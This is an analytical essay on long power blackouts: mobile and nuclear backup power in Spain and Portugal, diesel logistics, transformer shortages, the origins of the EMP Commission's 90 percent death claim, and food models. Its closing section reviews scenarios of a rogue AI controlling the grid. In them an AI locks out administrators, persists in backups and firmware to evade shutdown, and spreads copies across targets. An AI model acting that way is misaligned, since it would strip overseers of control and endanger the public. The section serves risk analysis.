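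That figure applies only to the worst-hit areas. A companion study of Portugal (Kehoe 2025, in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*) compares the country with Spain and implies that no Spanish operator lost much more than a third of its users nationwide.

Operators made their batteries last longer by switching off 5G, because its most power-hungry antennas typically use two to three times as much electricity as a basic 4G one. Suppose a mast has a 12-kilowatt-hour battery and normally draws 3 kilowatts. Halving its power use doubles its running time:

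12 ÷ 3 = 4 hours

12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 hours

But this also reduces how much traffic the mast can carry. Home internet had failed, so people used mobile networks more than usual, and mobile data slowed sharply.

Networks differed more in Portugal than in Spain:

| Portuguese operator | Largest share of users without service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MEO | just over 16% | Large batteries at many masts |
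| NOS | nearly 30% | More backup than Vodafone at its own sites |
| Vodafone | almost 70% | Very uneven backup between sites |
| DIGI | more than 90% | Small batteries and possibly a failure in its central equipment |

DIGI's losses passed 90 percent within four hours, and its network was still crippled a day later, after the grid had recovered, so larger batteries at the masts alone might not have helped its customers much. The differences between operators are much more certain than the explanations in the table, which Kehoe inferred from the timing of the losses because he did not have an inventory of each operator's batteries. MEO and DIGI faced the same blackout, so a mobile network's performance depends heavily on how its owner prepares.

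In Spain, Vodafone's users were on average less than half as likely as Orange's to lose service between four and eight hours after the collapse. Kehoe suggests that Vodafone had modest batteries at most of its sites, while Orange had larger ones at fewer sites. Movistar took almost a day and a half to get its losses below 2 percent, probably because it serves more rural areas, where staff may have to travel to a site to restart a generator.

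Even operators with good batteries restored most of their masts only when grid power returned. In parts of Andalusia, more than half of users still had no service at 6 a.m. the next day.

### The diesels at Spain's nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. Spain has seven reactors at five sites. Four were running when the grid collapsed, and the other three were already shut down but still needed power for cooling. *Summary report on the events and actions of the NPPs* (2026), by Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, found that diesel generators powered essential equipment at all seven.

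One generator failed to start at Trillo, which was shut down for refuelling. Three others started, and a further emergency generator automatically took over from the failed one. The plant still had more working generators than the two the rules required during refuelling.

How unlikely is it that too few would start? Suppose each of four generators has a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent. Fewer than two start only if at least three fail:

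4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about one chance in 250,000. The real chance is higher, because a flood or a batch of bad fuel can disable several generators together.

Outside power arrived within a few hours, but three sites lost restored lines again because the grid was still unstable. One line to Trillo dropped out four times before it stayed connected from 20:28. CSN attributes some of these difficulties to procedures that assumed a local outage with a working grid nearby, so staff had to repeat many steps. The plants ended their emergency alerts 5 to 15 hours after the collapse. If they store seven days of fuel, as American plants typically do, running the generators for 15 hours would have used less than a tenth of it.

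This is good evidence that the backup systems work for a day, but only modest evidence that they would work for a week or a month. At Almaraz, the regulator's inspectors could not phone its emergency centre until 21:35. A plant that needed more diesel would have had to order it over the same unreliable phone networks.

### New rules in Spain and Portugal

Spanish law in 2025 set no minimum backup time for mobile masts, according to *Power outage*, a campaigning article on a personal website. On 2 December 2025, Spain's digital ministry published a draft decree that would require operators to keep mobile coverage for at least four hours after losing grid power (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025). Telecinco's *El Gobierno obligará a mantener cuatro horas la cobertura móvil* (2026) reported that the rule would cover 50 percent of the population in its first year, 65 percent in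 the second and 75 percent in the third.

Spain's government originally wanted backup batteries to guarantee 85 percent mobile coverage in a blackout but lowered the target to 75 percent after consulting operators and the regulator, according to Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage*. Its decree would also require 24 hours of backup at sites whose failure could affect the whole country, such as control centres, and 12 hours at sites that serve several regions.

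El Español's *El Gobierno aprobará antes de fin de año el decreto* (2026) reports that the government estimates the cost for mobile networks at 51 to 73 million euros, or about 1 to 1.50 euros for each of Spain's roughly 49 million people. This is cheap, possibly partly because many masts already have batteries.

Spain's networks may already have come close to meeting the four-hour target on the day of the blackout. After two hours, even the worst-performing network still served about 88 percent of its users, and losses then grew slowly for a while. The rule would mainly prevent a collapse as early as DIGI's in Portugal. It would not have kept phones working through the evening, when service in Spain was at its worst. Batteries would need to store four and a half times as much energy as a four-hour battery to cover the roughly 18 hours Spain took to restore nearly all demand.

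The European Union had cleared the anti-blackout decree by 26 October 2026, and it was awaiting cabinet approval, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026). It would let phone companies share the cost with the firms that own the masts. Kehoe cites Norway and Finland as countries with stricter oversight of how well networks withstand such failures.

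In April 2026, a Portuguese parliamentary working group recommended extending backup energy to 72 hours at hospitals, health centres, nursing homes and emergency services, and to 24 hours at other critical sites (Euronews, *'It felt like the world was ending'*, 2026). These proposals are not law. A 72-hour supply would have covered Portugal's 2025 blackout several times over, but not the four days that some parts of the United States waited for power in 2003.

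### Why generators fail

Most emergency generators sit idle almost all year and then have to start within seconds. A weak starter battery is a common reason for failure, and someone may also have left the controls switched off after maintenance. Even if the engine starts, the transfer switch, which switches the building from the grid to the generator, can jam.

Fuel can deteriorate in storage. Water collects in the tank, microbes grow in the water, and the resulting sludge clogs the engine's filters. A short test may not reveal this, because the engine may draw only a little clean fuel. American standards for hospital generators require a monthly test of at least 30 minutes and a test of at least four hours every three years. A generator that passes these tests can still overheat on its second day at full power.

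A diesel engine turns more than half of its fuel's energy into heat, so it needs a steady flow of air and coolant. A blocked radiator, a broken fan belt or a hot, badly ventilated room can stop it. Running at very low power lets unburned fuel build up in the exhaust, which can eventually damage the engine, so a generator much larger than its building needs is not necessarily safer.

Flooding can cut off backup power even at a site with many generators. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded generators and the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators could still supply power. At New York's Bellevue Hospital in 2012, generators on an upper floor stayed dry during Hurricane Sandy, but flooding disabled the fuel pumps in the basement. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs until the hospital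 was evacuated.

Maintenance is also harder to postpone during a long outage. Many diesel engines need an oil change about every 250 hours, or roughly every ten days of continuous running, and the engine normally has to stop for it. A hospital with only one generator would lose power during the oil change unless it could borrow another generator.

To see how the risk grows, suppose a well-kept generator has a 1 percent chance of failing to start and then fails on average once in 2,000 hours. If nobody repairs it, the chance that it is still running after t hours is:

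0.99 × e^(−t/2,000)

| Length of outage | Chance that one generator fails | Chance that two independent generators both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 0.05% |
| 2 weeks | 16% | 3% |
| 90 days | 66% | 44% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a neglected generator would be less reliable. A spare generator gives excellent protection for a day but much less over three months, unless someone can repair the first generator before the second fails. Mechanics and parts therefore matter almost as much as fuel in a long blackout.

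### How much diesel a thousand generators burn

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. A large generator turns roughly 37 percent of that into electricity, so each litre yields about 3.7 kilowatt-hours. A 1-megawatt generator at full power therefore burns:

1,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 270 litres an hour

A generator burning 270 litres an hour empties a 10,000-litre tank in about 37 hours. Running it for the 72 hours proposed in Portugal would take about 19,400 litres. Some sites may not have the space or a permit for that much fuel. The Portuguese working group also addressed the limit on how much these sites may store.

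Switching off less important equipment makes the fuel last longer, but halving the power does not double the running time, because an engine is less efficient at low power. At half power the same generator might burn 145 litres an hour, so its tank would last about 69 hours rather than the 74 hours that doubling would give.

A thousand of these generators at full power would need:

1,000 × 270 × 24 ≈ 6.5 million litres a day

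Diesel generators supplying 1,000 megawatts would burn about 6.5 million litres of fuel a day, or 216 tanker loads of 30,000 litres. That would replace only about 4 percent of the power Spain was using just before its grid collapsed. Spanish road traffic normally burns roughly 70 million litres of diesel a day, so the generators would need less than a tenth of that amount. A country with normal fuel supplies would probably have enough diesel for its most important generators at first.

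Delivering the fuel is harder. If each of a thousand sites refilled its tank when a quarter of the fuel was left, each would need 7,500 litres every 28 hours, for a total of about 860 deliveries a day. A tanker that could serve four sites per load and carry three loads a day would make 12 of those deliveries, so the job would need 72 tankers and enough drivers to run them on roads without working traffic lights.

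Small generators use very little fuel but need far more refuelling visits. If a country put a generator at each of 30,000 mobile masts, and each burned 1.2 litres an hour, together they would need about 860,000 litres a day, or 29 tanker loads. But with 200-litre tanks, crews would have to refill about 4,300 masts every day. That work, more than the price of diesel, is probably why operators rely mostly on batteries.

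### Getting a tanker to the hospital

Fuel depots normally use electric pumps to load tankers and electronic meters to record how much each one takes. A depot without backup power may be unable to load tankers even if it has plenty of fuel. Depots get much of their fuel through pipelines, which also need pumps, and from refineries that can take days to restart after losing power. A generator that burns natural gas doesn't need tanker deliveries, but it depends on gas facilities that may need grid power, as they did in Texas in 2021.

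A hospital also has to tell its supplier that it needs fuel, but by late evening on the day of the Iberian blackout, it might have been unable to phone. The supplier may be unable to check orders or take payment if its computers are down. Agreeing in advance on fixed delivery times and later billing would remove both problems at almost no cost. But suppliers often promise priority to many customers, and they cannot keep every promise when those customers all lose power together.

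European Union countries must hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. Governments designed these stocks mainly for interruptions in oil supply, not for blackouts. Some of the oil is crude, which must be refined before a hospital can use it. The stocks would still be very useful in a blackout if the largest depots had their own generators.

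Governments can also decide who gets fuel first. Britain's emergency plan allows ministers to reserve some filling stations for emergency services and limit how much other drivers can buy. During a strike by tanker drivers in 2019, Portugal's government reserved some stations for priority vehicles and limited ordinary drivers to 15 litres at other stations. Electricity was working normally during that strike, but in a blackout a reserved station would need a generator to pump fuel.

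Fuel deliveries can recover long before the grid does, as they did in Puerto Rico, where fuel arrived by sea from countries with working grids. But a large site can still run out of fuel, even with plenty nearby, if it burns fuel faster than trucks can deliver it. The Texas black-start plant that needed 7 to 20 days to refill its tanks had this problem.

### What solar panels and batteries can replace

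Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but most rooftop systems switch off in a blackout to protect people repairing the lines. To keep using its panels, a home needs equipment that disconnects it from the grid and runs it independently, usually with a battery. Many homes with panels do not have this equipment.

With solar panels and a battery, a home can go a long time without the grid if it uses little electricity. A fridge, a few lights, a router and some phones need perhaps 3 kilowatt-hours a day. In southern Spain, 4 kilowatts of panels might produce 10 kilowatt-hours on a typical December day, enough to run these and refill the battery. In a dark northern winter, the same panels might produce only 2 or 3 kilowatt-hours a day, while electric heating could need ten times that. They could then power the lights and phones but not keep the house warm.

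Replacing a hospital's diesel generators is far more difficult. A hospital that uses 1 megawatt all day needs 24,000 kilowatt-hours. If each kilowatt of panels produces 5 kilowatt-hours on a good day and takes up 5 square metres, the hospital needs:

24,000 ÷ 5 = 4,800 kilowatts of panels

4,800 × 5 = 24,000 square metres

A hospital running on solar power would need panels covering more than three football pitches, or nearly seven in winter, when output might be half as high. It would also need a battery to get through the night. A battery that stored as much electricity as a generator can make from 10,000 litres of diesel would hold about 37 megawatt-hours and fill around eight shipping containers. Few city hospitals have room for both the panels and the battery.

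A smaller system can still save fuel. If panels supply 30 percent of the hospital's electricity, a tank that lasted 37 hours would last about 53:

37 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 53 hours

Batteries are also useful on their own when power is rationed, as at the water company in Mykolaiv, because the grid comes back often enough to recharge them. In a blackout lasting weeks, the company would have needed a generator as well.

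Solar panels and batteries may therefore help most at small sites such as rural mobile masts, clinics and village water pumps. They would save little diesel but could spare crews thousands of refuelling trips, leaving more drivers and trucks to supply hospitals and large water plants. A mast drawing 1.5 kilowatts uses 36 kilowatt-hours a day and would need about 36 square metres of panels in good weather, or twice that in winter. Many rural masts have room for this beside them, but crowded city rooftops rarely do.

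## What is claimed about a blackout lasting a year

The best-known prediction about a year without electricity is that up to 90 percent of Americans would die. It became famous through a US government commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment. The commission mainly studied the pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground. No large country has lost its whole grid for a year, so the figures quoted for such a blackout rest on very different kinds of evidence.

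| Figure | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% of Americans dead within a year | Guess | A novel and a comparison with the 1800s |
| No nationwide grid failure after an EMP | Modelled | Simulations and laboratory tests |
| Average wait of 128 weeks for a US power transformer | Measured | Industry survey, 2025 |
| Nine lost substations could black out the United States | Modelled | Unpublished simulations |
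| Vital supplies fail within days | Expert judgement | German parliamentary study |
| Crop yields down 35–48% once stocks run out | Modelled | Statistics on present-day farms |
| About 0.4% of Gaza's people dead from non-violent causes, beyond the normal number, in 15 months | Estimated from a sample | Household survey |

### Where the 90 percent figure came from

Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman, was the commission's main champion in Congress. At a 2004 hearing, he recalled that commission member Lowell Wood, a physicist, had compared an EMP attack to a time machine that would take the country back a century. Bartlett had objected that the technology of a century ago could not support today's population. Wood answered, "The population will shrink until it can be supported by the technology," according to the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the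 Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S* (2005).

The percentage entered the record in July 2008, when Bartlett told the commission's chairman, William Graham, about *One Second After*, an unpublished novel in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range" (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). Graham admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, but he reasoned that a basically rural economy could support perhaps 30 million, or 10 percent.

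That reasoning depends heavily on which past year one picks. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its population more than doubled by 1900, when almost no farms had electricity:

| Year | US population | Implied deaths out of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 90% |
| 1880 | 50 million | 83% |
| 1900 | 76 million | 75% |

The United States could have fed more people than it had in 1900, since it was exporting large amounts of grain. But Americans in 1900 had horses, hand tools and wells, and many knew how to farm. Most Americans today have none of these, so they could do worse than the comparison suggests. A past population therefore can't establish how many people would survive a year without power.

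The commission's own reports used vaguer language. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes the 2008 report as saying that "many people may ultimately die", with no percentage. A later report, quoted in Secure the Grid (2018), warned of "the death of a large fraction of the American people" but added that planning could reduce the damage. The National Interest also quotes Wood as saying the commission estimated that a blackout of more than a year would kill tens of millions of people, "perhaps a great deal more". He then said that most Americans would die, which would have meant at least 150 million deaths.

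Graham, the commission's chairman, was responding to William Forstchen's novel, but other people later presented his remark as a finding of the commission. Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds dead or 90 percent dead, and attributed both to the 2008 report. The National Interest's *The Threat of EMP Attack is Very Real* says that several of the commission's reports reached the 90 percent conclusion. Forstchen also credited the figure to the commission in 2025, according to AllSides' *Author* (2025).

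Nobody seems to have published a model that produces the 90 percent death toll. The figure is a guess by people who knew a great deal about nuclear weapons and electronics but did not calculate how food, water and disease would affect survival over the year. It could still be right, and the lack of a model does not show that deaths would be few.

### What an EMP would do to a grid

A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse in three parts. The first is extremely short and can damage electronics, including the relays that protect power lines. The second resembles lightning and probably does little to a transmission grid. The third can last for minutes and acts like a severe solar storm. It drives slowly changing currents along power lines and into transformers, which heat up and absorb so much reactive power that voltage can collapse.

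EPRI (2019) studied these effects for three years with laboratory tests and computer models. It concluded that an EMP could black out a region but would not cause a nationwide grid failure, and that damage to large power transformers would be minimal. It also concluded that recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts if grid companies had first installed protection against the short pulse, such as shielded cables and surge protectors.

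The engineer George Baker told a Senate committee in 2019 that no regulations required civilian infrastructure to have such protection, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. EPRI studied only the transmission grid, and it acknowledged that it could not be sure how damaged relays would behave or how damaged generator controls would affect the grid. Randy Horton, an EPRI technical expert, said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that he did not want people to think EPRI had solved the problem.

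The commission's defenders think EPRI was far too optimistic. In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), military and civilian specialists object that EPRI left out power plants and local distribution networks. They say EPRI assumed a late pulse with only 41 percent of the peak strength the commission recommended planning for. They also say relays failed at much lower voltages in the commission's tests than in EPRI's, and point out that electricity companies fund EPRI. More than 60 of these companies supported this study, according to EPRI, and they might have to pay for any protection.

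EPRI estimated that about 5 percent of transmission line terminals could have a damaged or disrupted relay in its main scenario, and 15 percent in a more severe one. The critics find it implausible that so many simultaneous failures would cut off less than half as much demand as the 2003 blackout, which began when a few lines touched trees. Their objection is reasonable, because a cascade can spread much further than the original damage. But the 2003 cascade damaged very little, and the blackout ended within days. For a large blackout to last a year, an EMP would also have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace.

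Graham reasoned that the pulse would disable the protective equipment first, leaving transformers and switches unprotected against what followed. This is physically plausible, but nobody has tested it on a modern grid. An American nuclear test in 1962 put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and Soviet tests in Kazakhstan reportedly damaged power supplies. Both grids were much simpler than today's and had far fewer electronics. Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies*, say an EMP could severely disrupt large grids and propose ways for control rooms to limit the effects of the late part of the pulse.

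Solar storms provide some evidence about the late pulse. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, and the transformer damage it caused elsewhere did not lead to a long blackout. Larger storms are possible, but predictions about them are easy to exaggerate. Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* describes a newspaper opinion article that cited the insurer Lloyd's for long blackouts affecting 40 million Americans. Lloyd's had given a range of 20 to 40 million people, with outages lasting from 16 days to two years.

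EPRI's conclusion that an EMP would not destroy many transformers is better supported than the commission's warnings, because EPRI published more of its tests and calculations. But its work provides only moderate evidence about the whole system and little evidence about a grid without the recommended protection.

### Waiting years for a transformer

The most plausible cause of a blackout lasting months or years in a rich country is the loss of many large power transformers at once. Some critical parts took up to a year to arrive when the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* was published in 2008, and the wait is now much longer.

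| Date | Typical wait for a large transformer |
|---|---|
| Before the COVID-19 pandemic | 7 to 14 months |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks |
| 2024 | about 120 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks, or 144 for units that connect power plants |
| 2026 | more than 24 months, and up to four years for some units |

Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026) gives the pre-pandemic figure, and Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives those for 2021 and 2024. Power Magazine reported the 2025 survey and an estimated 30 percent shortfall in the US supply of power transformers that year. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) gives the four-year wait for high-capacity units.

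American factories could not quickly make enough replacement transformers. *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026), from the investment blog Awesome Capital, says that the United States imports about 80 percent of its large transformers and has only one domestic producer of the special steel for their cores. Skilled workers wind much of each transformer by hand, and a new factory needs years to train them.

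These waits do not mean that a transformer takes two and a half years to build. Most of the time is spent in a queue, and in an emergency a government could send finished units to the places that needed them most. The United States bought roughly 750 large power transformers in 2019. If it still received 750 a year and each buyer waited 128 weeks, the number on order at any moment would be:

750 × (128 ÷ 52) ≈ 1,850

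Factories would finish about 14 of these transformers each week. Replacing 100 destroyed transformers would take about seven weeks of normal deliveries, and replacing 1,000 about 16 months. The real delay would be longer, because a unit built for one substation may not suit another, and moving one requires special railway wagons and roads that can carry it.

Spare transformers would shorten the wait. American electricity companies have agreements to share them, and one company stores spares in warehouses for its subscribers, but there is no complete public count of the spares that would fit where they were needed. In 2012 the US government and industry tested a set of emergency transformers designed to fit many substations. Crews moved the set between states, installed it and had it running in less than six days. Ordering a transformer from a factory takes far longer, so a recovery this fast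 depends on spares that have already been built.

A grid with too few transformers can still supply some of its customers. Ukraine's crews have kept electricity flowing through damaged substations with mobile units and temporary connections, and Cuba has restarted its grid many times when it could generate only a third of the power it needed. After a severe loss of transformers, Americans near working plants might have a few hours of power a day while other areas had none. That would be terrible, but people could pump water and mill grain during those hours.

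The main danger is that the restart fails. *What if America Went Completely Dark?* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes an article in which the journalist Christopher Cox warns that many companies need fossil fuels to black-start their plants, so the chances of restoring the grid would fall as fuel stocks ran out. This concern is reasonable, since Texas had trouble with its black-start plants in 2021. Hydroelectric plants would be less affected, so power might return first in areas that have them.

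### Could losing a few substations black out the country?

In 2014 The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal analysis by FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Simulations in the analysis suggested that losing nine of the country's roughly 55,000 substations when demand was high could black out the whole mainland. A memo quoted in the article said that, under even worse assumptions, the blackout could last at least 18 months.

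Electricity industry representatives questioned the assumptions, and FERC's acting head criticized the newspaper for publishing sensitive information. The full analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot check how the model treated automatic protection or operators' actions. The mainland has three main grids, joined mostly by direct-current links that do not spread a frequency collapse between them, so all three would have to collapse separately for the whole mainland to lose power.

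A few losses could plausibly start a huge cascade, as happened in 2003. The claimed 18-month duration is much more doubtful. Nine substations contain a tiny fraction of the country's transformers, and operators could restart most of the grid around them, though the areas that depended on them might have rationing for a long time. An attack on a Californian substation more than a decade ago put it out of service for nearly a month, according to Fitzgerald, but operators rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. That is weak evidence about the loss of nine substations, because the grid is built to survive the loss of one.

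### What German researchers expected after two weeks

In 2011, the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment published *What Happens During a Blackout*, a more careful study of daily life without power. It traces the effects of a hypothetical outage across several German states, lasting at least two weeks, on one service after another. Most phones would fail within hours or a few days. Shops would soon run out of food, hospitals would struggle once their generators ran short of fuel, and animals in closed barns could suffocate when the ventilation stopped.

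The researchers concluded that within days the authorities could no longer guarantee vital supplies throughout the affected area, and that a collapse of society would be very hard to prevent. They based this judgement on interviews, documents and knowledge of each sector, and did not estimate how many people would die. A 2010 report by NERC and the US Energy Department similarly predicted that the first days would bring shortages of food, water and fuel, followed by widespread unrest.

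Phones, pumps and generators have failed in Spain, Detroit and elsewhere in much the way the German study described. Its prediction of social collapse has been less accurate. Two weeks after Hurricane Maria, only about 5 percent of Puerto Rico's electricity customers had power, and although many people died, the territory's government and most communities kept functioning. Help from the mainland was arriving by then, so the prediction may still be right for a region that receives too little help. The study also showed how quickly that help would have to come.

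### Farming without electricity or industry

Starvation is the main cause of death in most versions of the 90 percent claim, so models of farm output are a useful check. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far yields of four major crops would fall if the whole world lost its electricity and industry. They fitted a statistical model to maps of present-day farms:

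ln(expected yield) = constant + nitrogen + pesticides + irrigation + machinery + climate and soil

Each term on the right has its own coefficient, and the effects multiply because the model uses a logarithm. If losing irrigation cut a field's yield by 20 percent and losing fertilizer cut it by 30 percent, losing both would leave 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, of the yield.

In the first year, farmers would lose all irrigation that relied on powered pumps, but tractors would keep running. The model's assumed diesel stock of about 147 million tonnes worldwide exceeds the roughly 111 million tonnes of oil products that farms use in a year. Leftover nitrogen fertilizer would cover about 12 percent of normal use. After the first year, farmers would have no tractors, factory-made fertilizer or pesticides. One ox or cow would work five hectares and supply about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year in manure.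 That is 8 kilograms per hectare, whereas American corn farmers often apply more than 100 kilograms per hectare.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yields in North America would fall by about 30 percent in the first year and almost 48 percent later. Africa's would fall by about 26 percent in both periods, because many of its farms already use few industrial inputs. Yields in parts of central Europe could fall by up to 75 percent.

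The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked data on seeds, tools and farmers' skills, and most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed every year instead of saving their own. The model also assumes that farmers still receive supplies and that someone can distribute the harvest. Its estimate that rice yields would rise without pesticides is a sign that the maps contain errors. An earlier version, *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), found somewhat smaller losses of 34 to 43 percent once stocks were gone, while older research based on pre-industrial yields suggested 60 percent.

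None of these losses comes close to explaining 90 percent deaths in the United States, which grows far more food than its people eat. A person could get 2,300 kilocalories a day from about 0.66 kilograms of corn. For 340 million Americans, that comes to:

340 million × 0.66 kg × 365 ≈ 82 million tonnes a year

The United States harvested roughly 380 million tonnes of corn in 2024, most of it for animal feed, fuel and export. If the harvest fell by 48 percent, about 198 million tonnes would remain, more than twice what Americans would need for basic calories. Even if three-quarters of the harvest were lost, enough would remain. People can't stay healthy on corn alone, but wheat, soybeans and slaughtered livestock would add to the food supply.

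Getting the food to people would be harder. Bartlett and Graham agreed in 2008 that a typical city had about three days' supply of food. Feeding everyone the corn ration would take about 224,000 tonnes a day, or 22 long grain trains, and someone would have to unload, grind and hand out the grain in thousands of towns. Trucks and backup generators would also need the diesel used on farms. Drinking water would become critical even sooner, because people can live for weeks without food but only days without water. Dirty water also spreads disease.

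Millions or even tens of millions of Americans could die in a complete year-long blackout if the government failed to move food and clean water. The food models do not support a death toll as high as 90 percent, but they cannot rule it out because they omit distribution, disease and violence.

### What Gaza shows

Gaza, where about 2.2 million people lived when the war began, is one of the few recent cases in which millions of people have gone without grid power for more than a year. It has had no general supply of utility power since October 2023, when Israel stopped supplying electricity and the territory's only power plant ran out of fuel. The main exception has been a line that supplied a desalination plant for part of that time.

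A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat estimated 75,200 violent deaths by early January 2025, after almost 15 months. It also estimated 8,540 deaths from other causes beyond the number expected in peacetime, with a 95 percent range of 4,540 to 12,500. As a share of the population:

8,540 ÷ 2,200,000 ≈ 0.4%

Violent and other excess deaths together came to about 3.8 percent of Gaza's population. More than 95 percent of people survived over a year without utility power, even with heavy bombing and severe shortages of food, fuel and medicine. This is strong evidence that losing grid electricity does not have to kill most of a population within a year.

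It is much weaker evidence about how many people a blackout alone would kill. The war destroyed hospitals, homes and water pipes, and Israel's restrictions on supplies made hunger and disease worse, so the lack of electricity can't be blamed for all 8,540 deaths. The survey also ended before Israel blocked all aid from March to May 2025 and before international experts confirmed famine in part of Gaza that August. Later deaths from hunger and disease would raise the estimate.

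Other factors kept the toll down. Gazans were used to long daily power cuts before the war, and many buildings had solar panels. Aid agencies brought in food, medicine and some fuel for hospitals and water pumps. Gaza could not have grown enough food for itself, so most of its people would probably have died without supplies from outside. American cities also depend on food from elsewhere.

### When nobody outside can help

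Puerto Rico had about 3,000 excess deaths in the months after Hurricane Maria, roughly 0.1 percent of its population, while supplies were arriving from places with electricity. In a regional blackout, outsiders can send fuel, food and repair crews, and people can leave. Help is likely to be less effective as the affected area grows, because more people need supplies and fewer places can send them.

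A blackout across the whole United States would still be regional in this sense, because other countries could keep building transformers. They could also supply food. The 82 million tonnes of grain needed for basic calories is roughly a fifth of what they export in a year. Buying that much would sharply raise food prices for poorer importers, and the grain would be hard to unload at ports without power, so foreign help could reduce starvation without preventing it everywhere.

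A global blackout would remove even that help, because transformer factories would have no electricity and governments would probably keep whatever food and fuel they had. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's food reserves would last only four to seven months. About 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops normally feed people directly, while most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. If harvests fell by 45 percent and people ate everything that was left, there might be just enough food, but only if it were divided almost perfectly between countries that had largely stopped trading.

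A worldwide blackout lasting a year has no precedent. Moersdorf and colleagues note that an EMP would mainly affect the countries at war and their neighbours, and that all but the largest solar storms affect only some regions. A worldwide blackout would probably require a nuclear war with many explosions, an extreme solar storm, a pandemic that kept essential workers at home, or cyberattacks on many separate grids that crews could not quickly reverse by hand. Any estimate of the death toll, whether 10 percent or 90 percent, is a guess.

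## Whether an AI in control of the grid could paralyze people

Some fear that an AI in control of the grid could stop people from acting at all, without having to starve them over a year. People need electricity to communicate, travel and organize, and computers now do much of the grid's switching. An AI that took over those computers could therefore cut off power to anyone who resisted it.

Writers on AI catastrophe usually treat control of the grid as one part of a larger scenario. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) writes that an AI that might threaten humanity would have deep links to key computer and physical systems, goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes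 a scenario that requires no hostile intent, in which an AI locks out its administrators and keeps optimizing without recognizing the harm. People try to take systems offline, but the AI is also in the backups and in firmware, the software built into equipment.

In 2025, RAND also ran four exercises in which serving and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers during a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The scenario then moved forward a week, and the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the scenario assumed the AI was already in computer systems worldwide, so the players' pessimism is not evidence that an AI could spread that widely.

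"Control of the grid" could mean turning the power off, keeping it off while crews respond, destroying equipment that takes years to replace, or choosing who gets electricity. An AI could have one of these abilities without the others, and their effects would be very different.

### Why a huge attack is hard to organize

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from a research centre on AI policy, gives the best reason to doubt the claim. It estimates that a grid attack causing 100 billion dollars of damage would have to black out about 100 million Americans for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough calculation using the 2015 attack in Ukraine, with 2.5 people per customer, supports this:

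100 million people × 168 hours ≈ 17 billion person-hours

225,000 customers × 2.5 × 6 hours ≈ 3.4 million person-hours

The larger attack would be about 5,000 times the size, or 10,000 times if the average Ukrainian customer had power back after three hours.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to an attack on that scale. The main limit seems to be organization, because the attackers would have to combine many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Knake had earlier judged in *Cyberattack on the US power grid* that disrupting the grid would be "extremely difficult but not impossible", since it would take months of planning and a team with broad expertise.

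This reply is weaker against an AI than against people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because so few people can carry out the most sophisticated attacks. He argues that AI agents will ease that shortage. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might be able to assign one to each target.

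GovAI also argues that the most capable states hold back because they fear retaliation. A rogue AI has no cities to lose, though it may fear that people will shut it down.

Attackers also have trouble predicting the effects of their actions, and more copies of an AI would not necessarily solve that. In Spain in 2025, operators who knew the system well helped push voltage up when they tried to stabilize the grid. An AI that aimed for a precise result, such as a blackout that spared its own data centers, could easily cause a different one.

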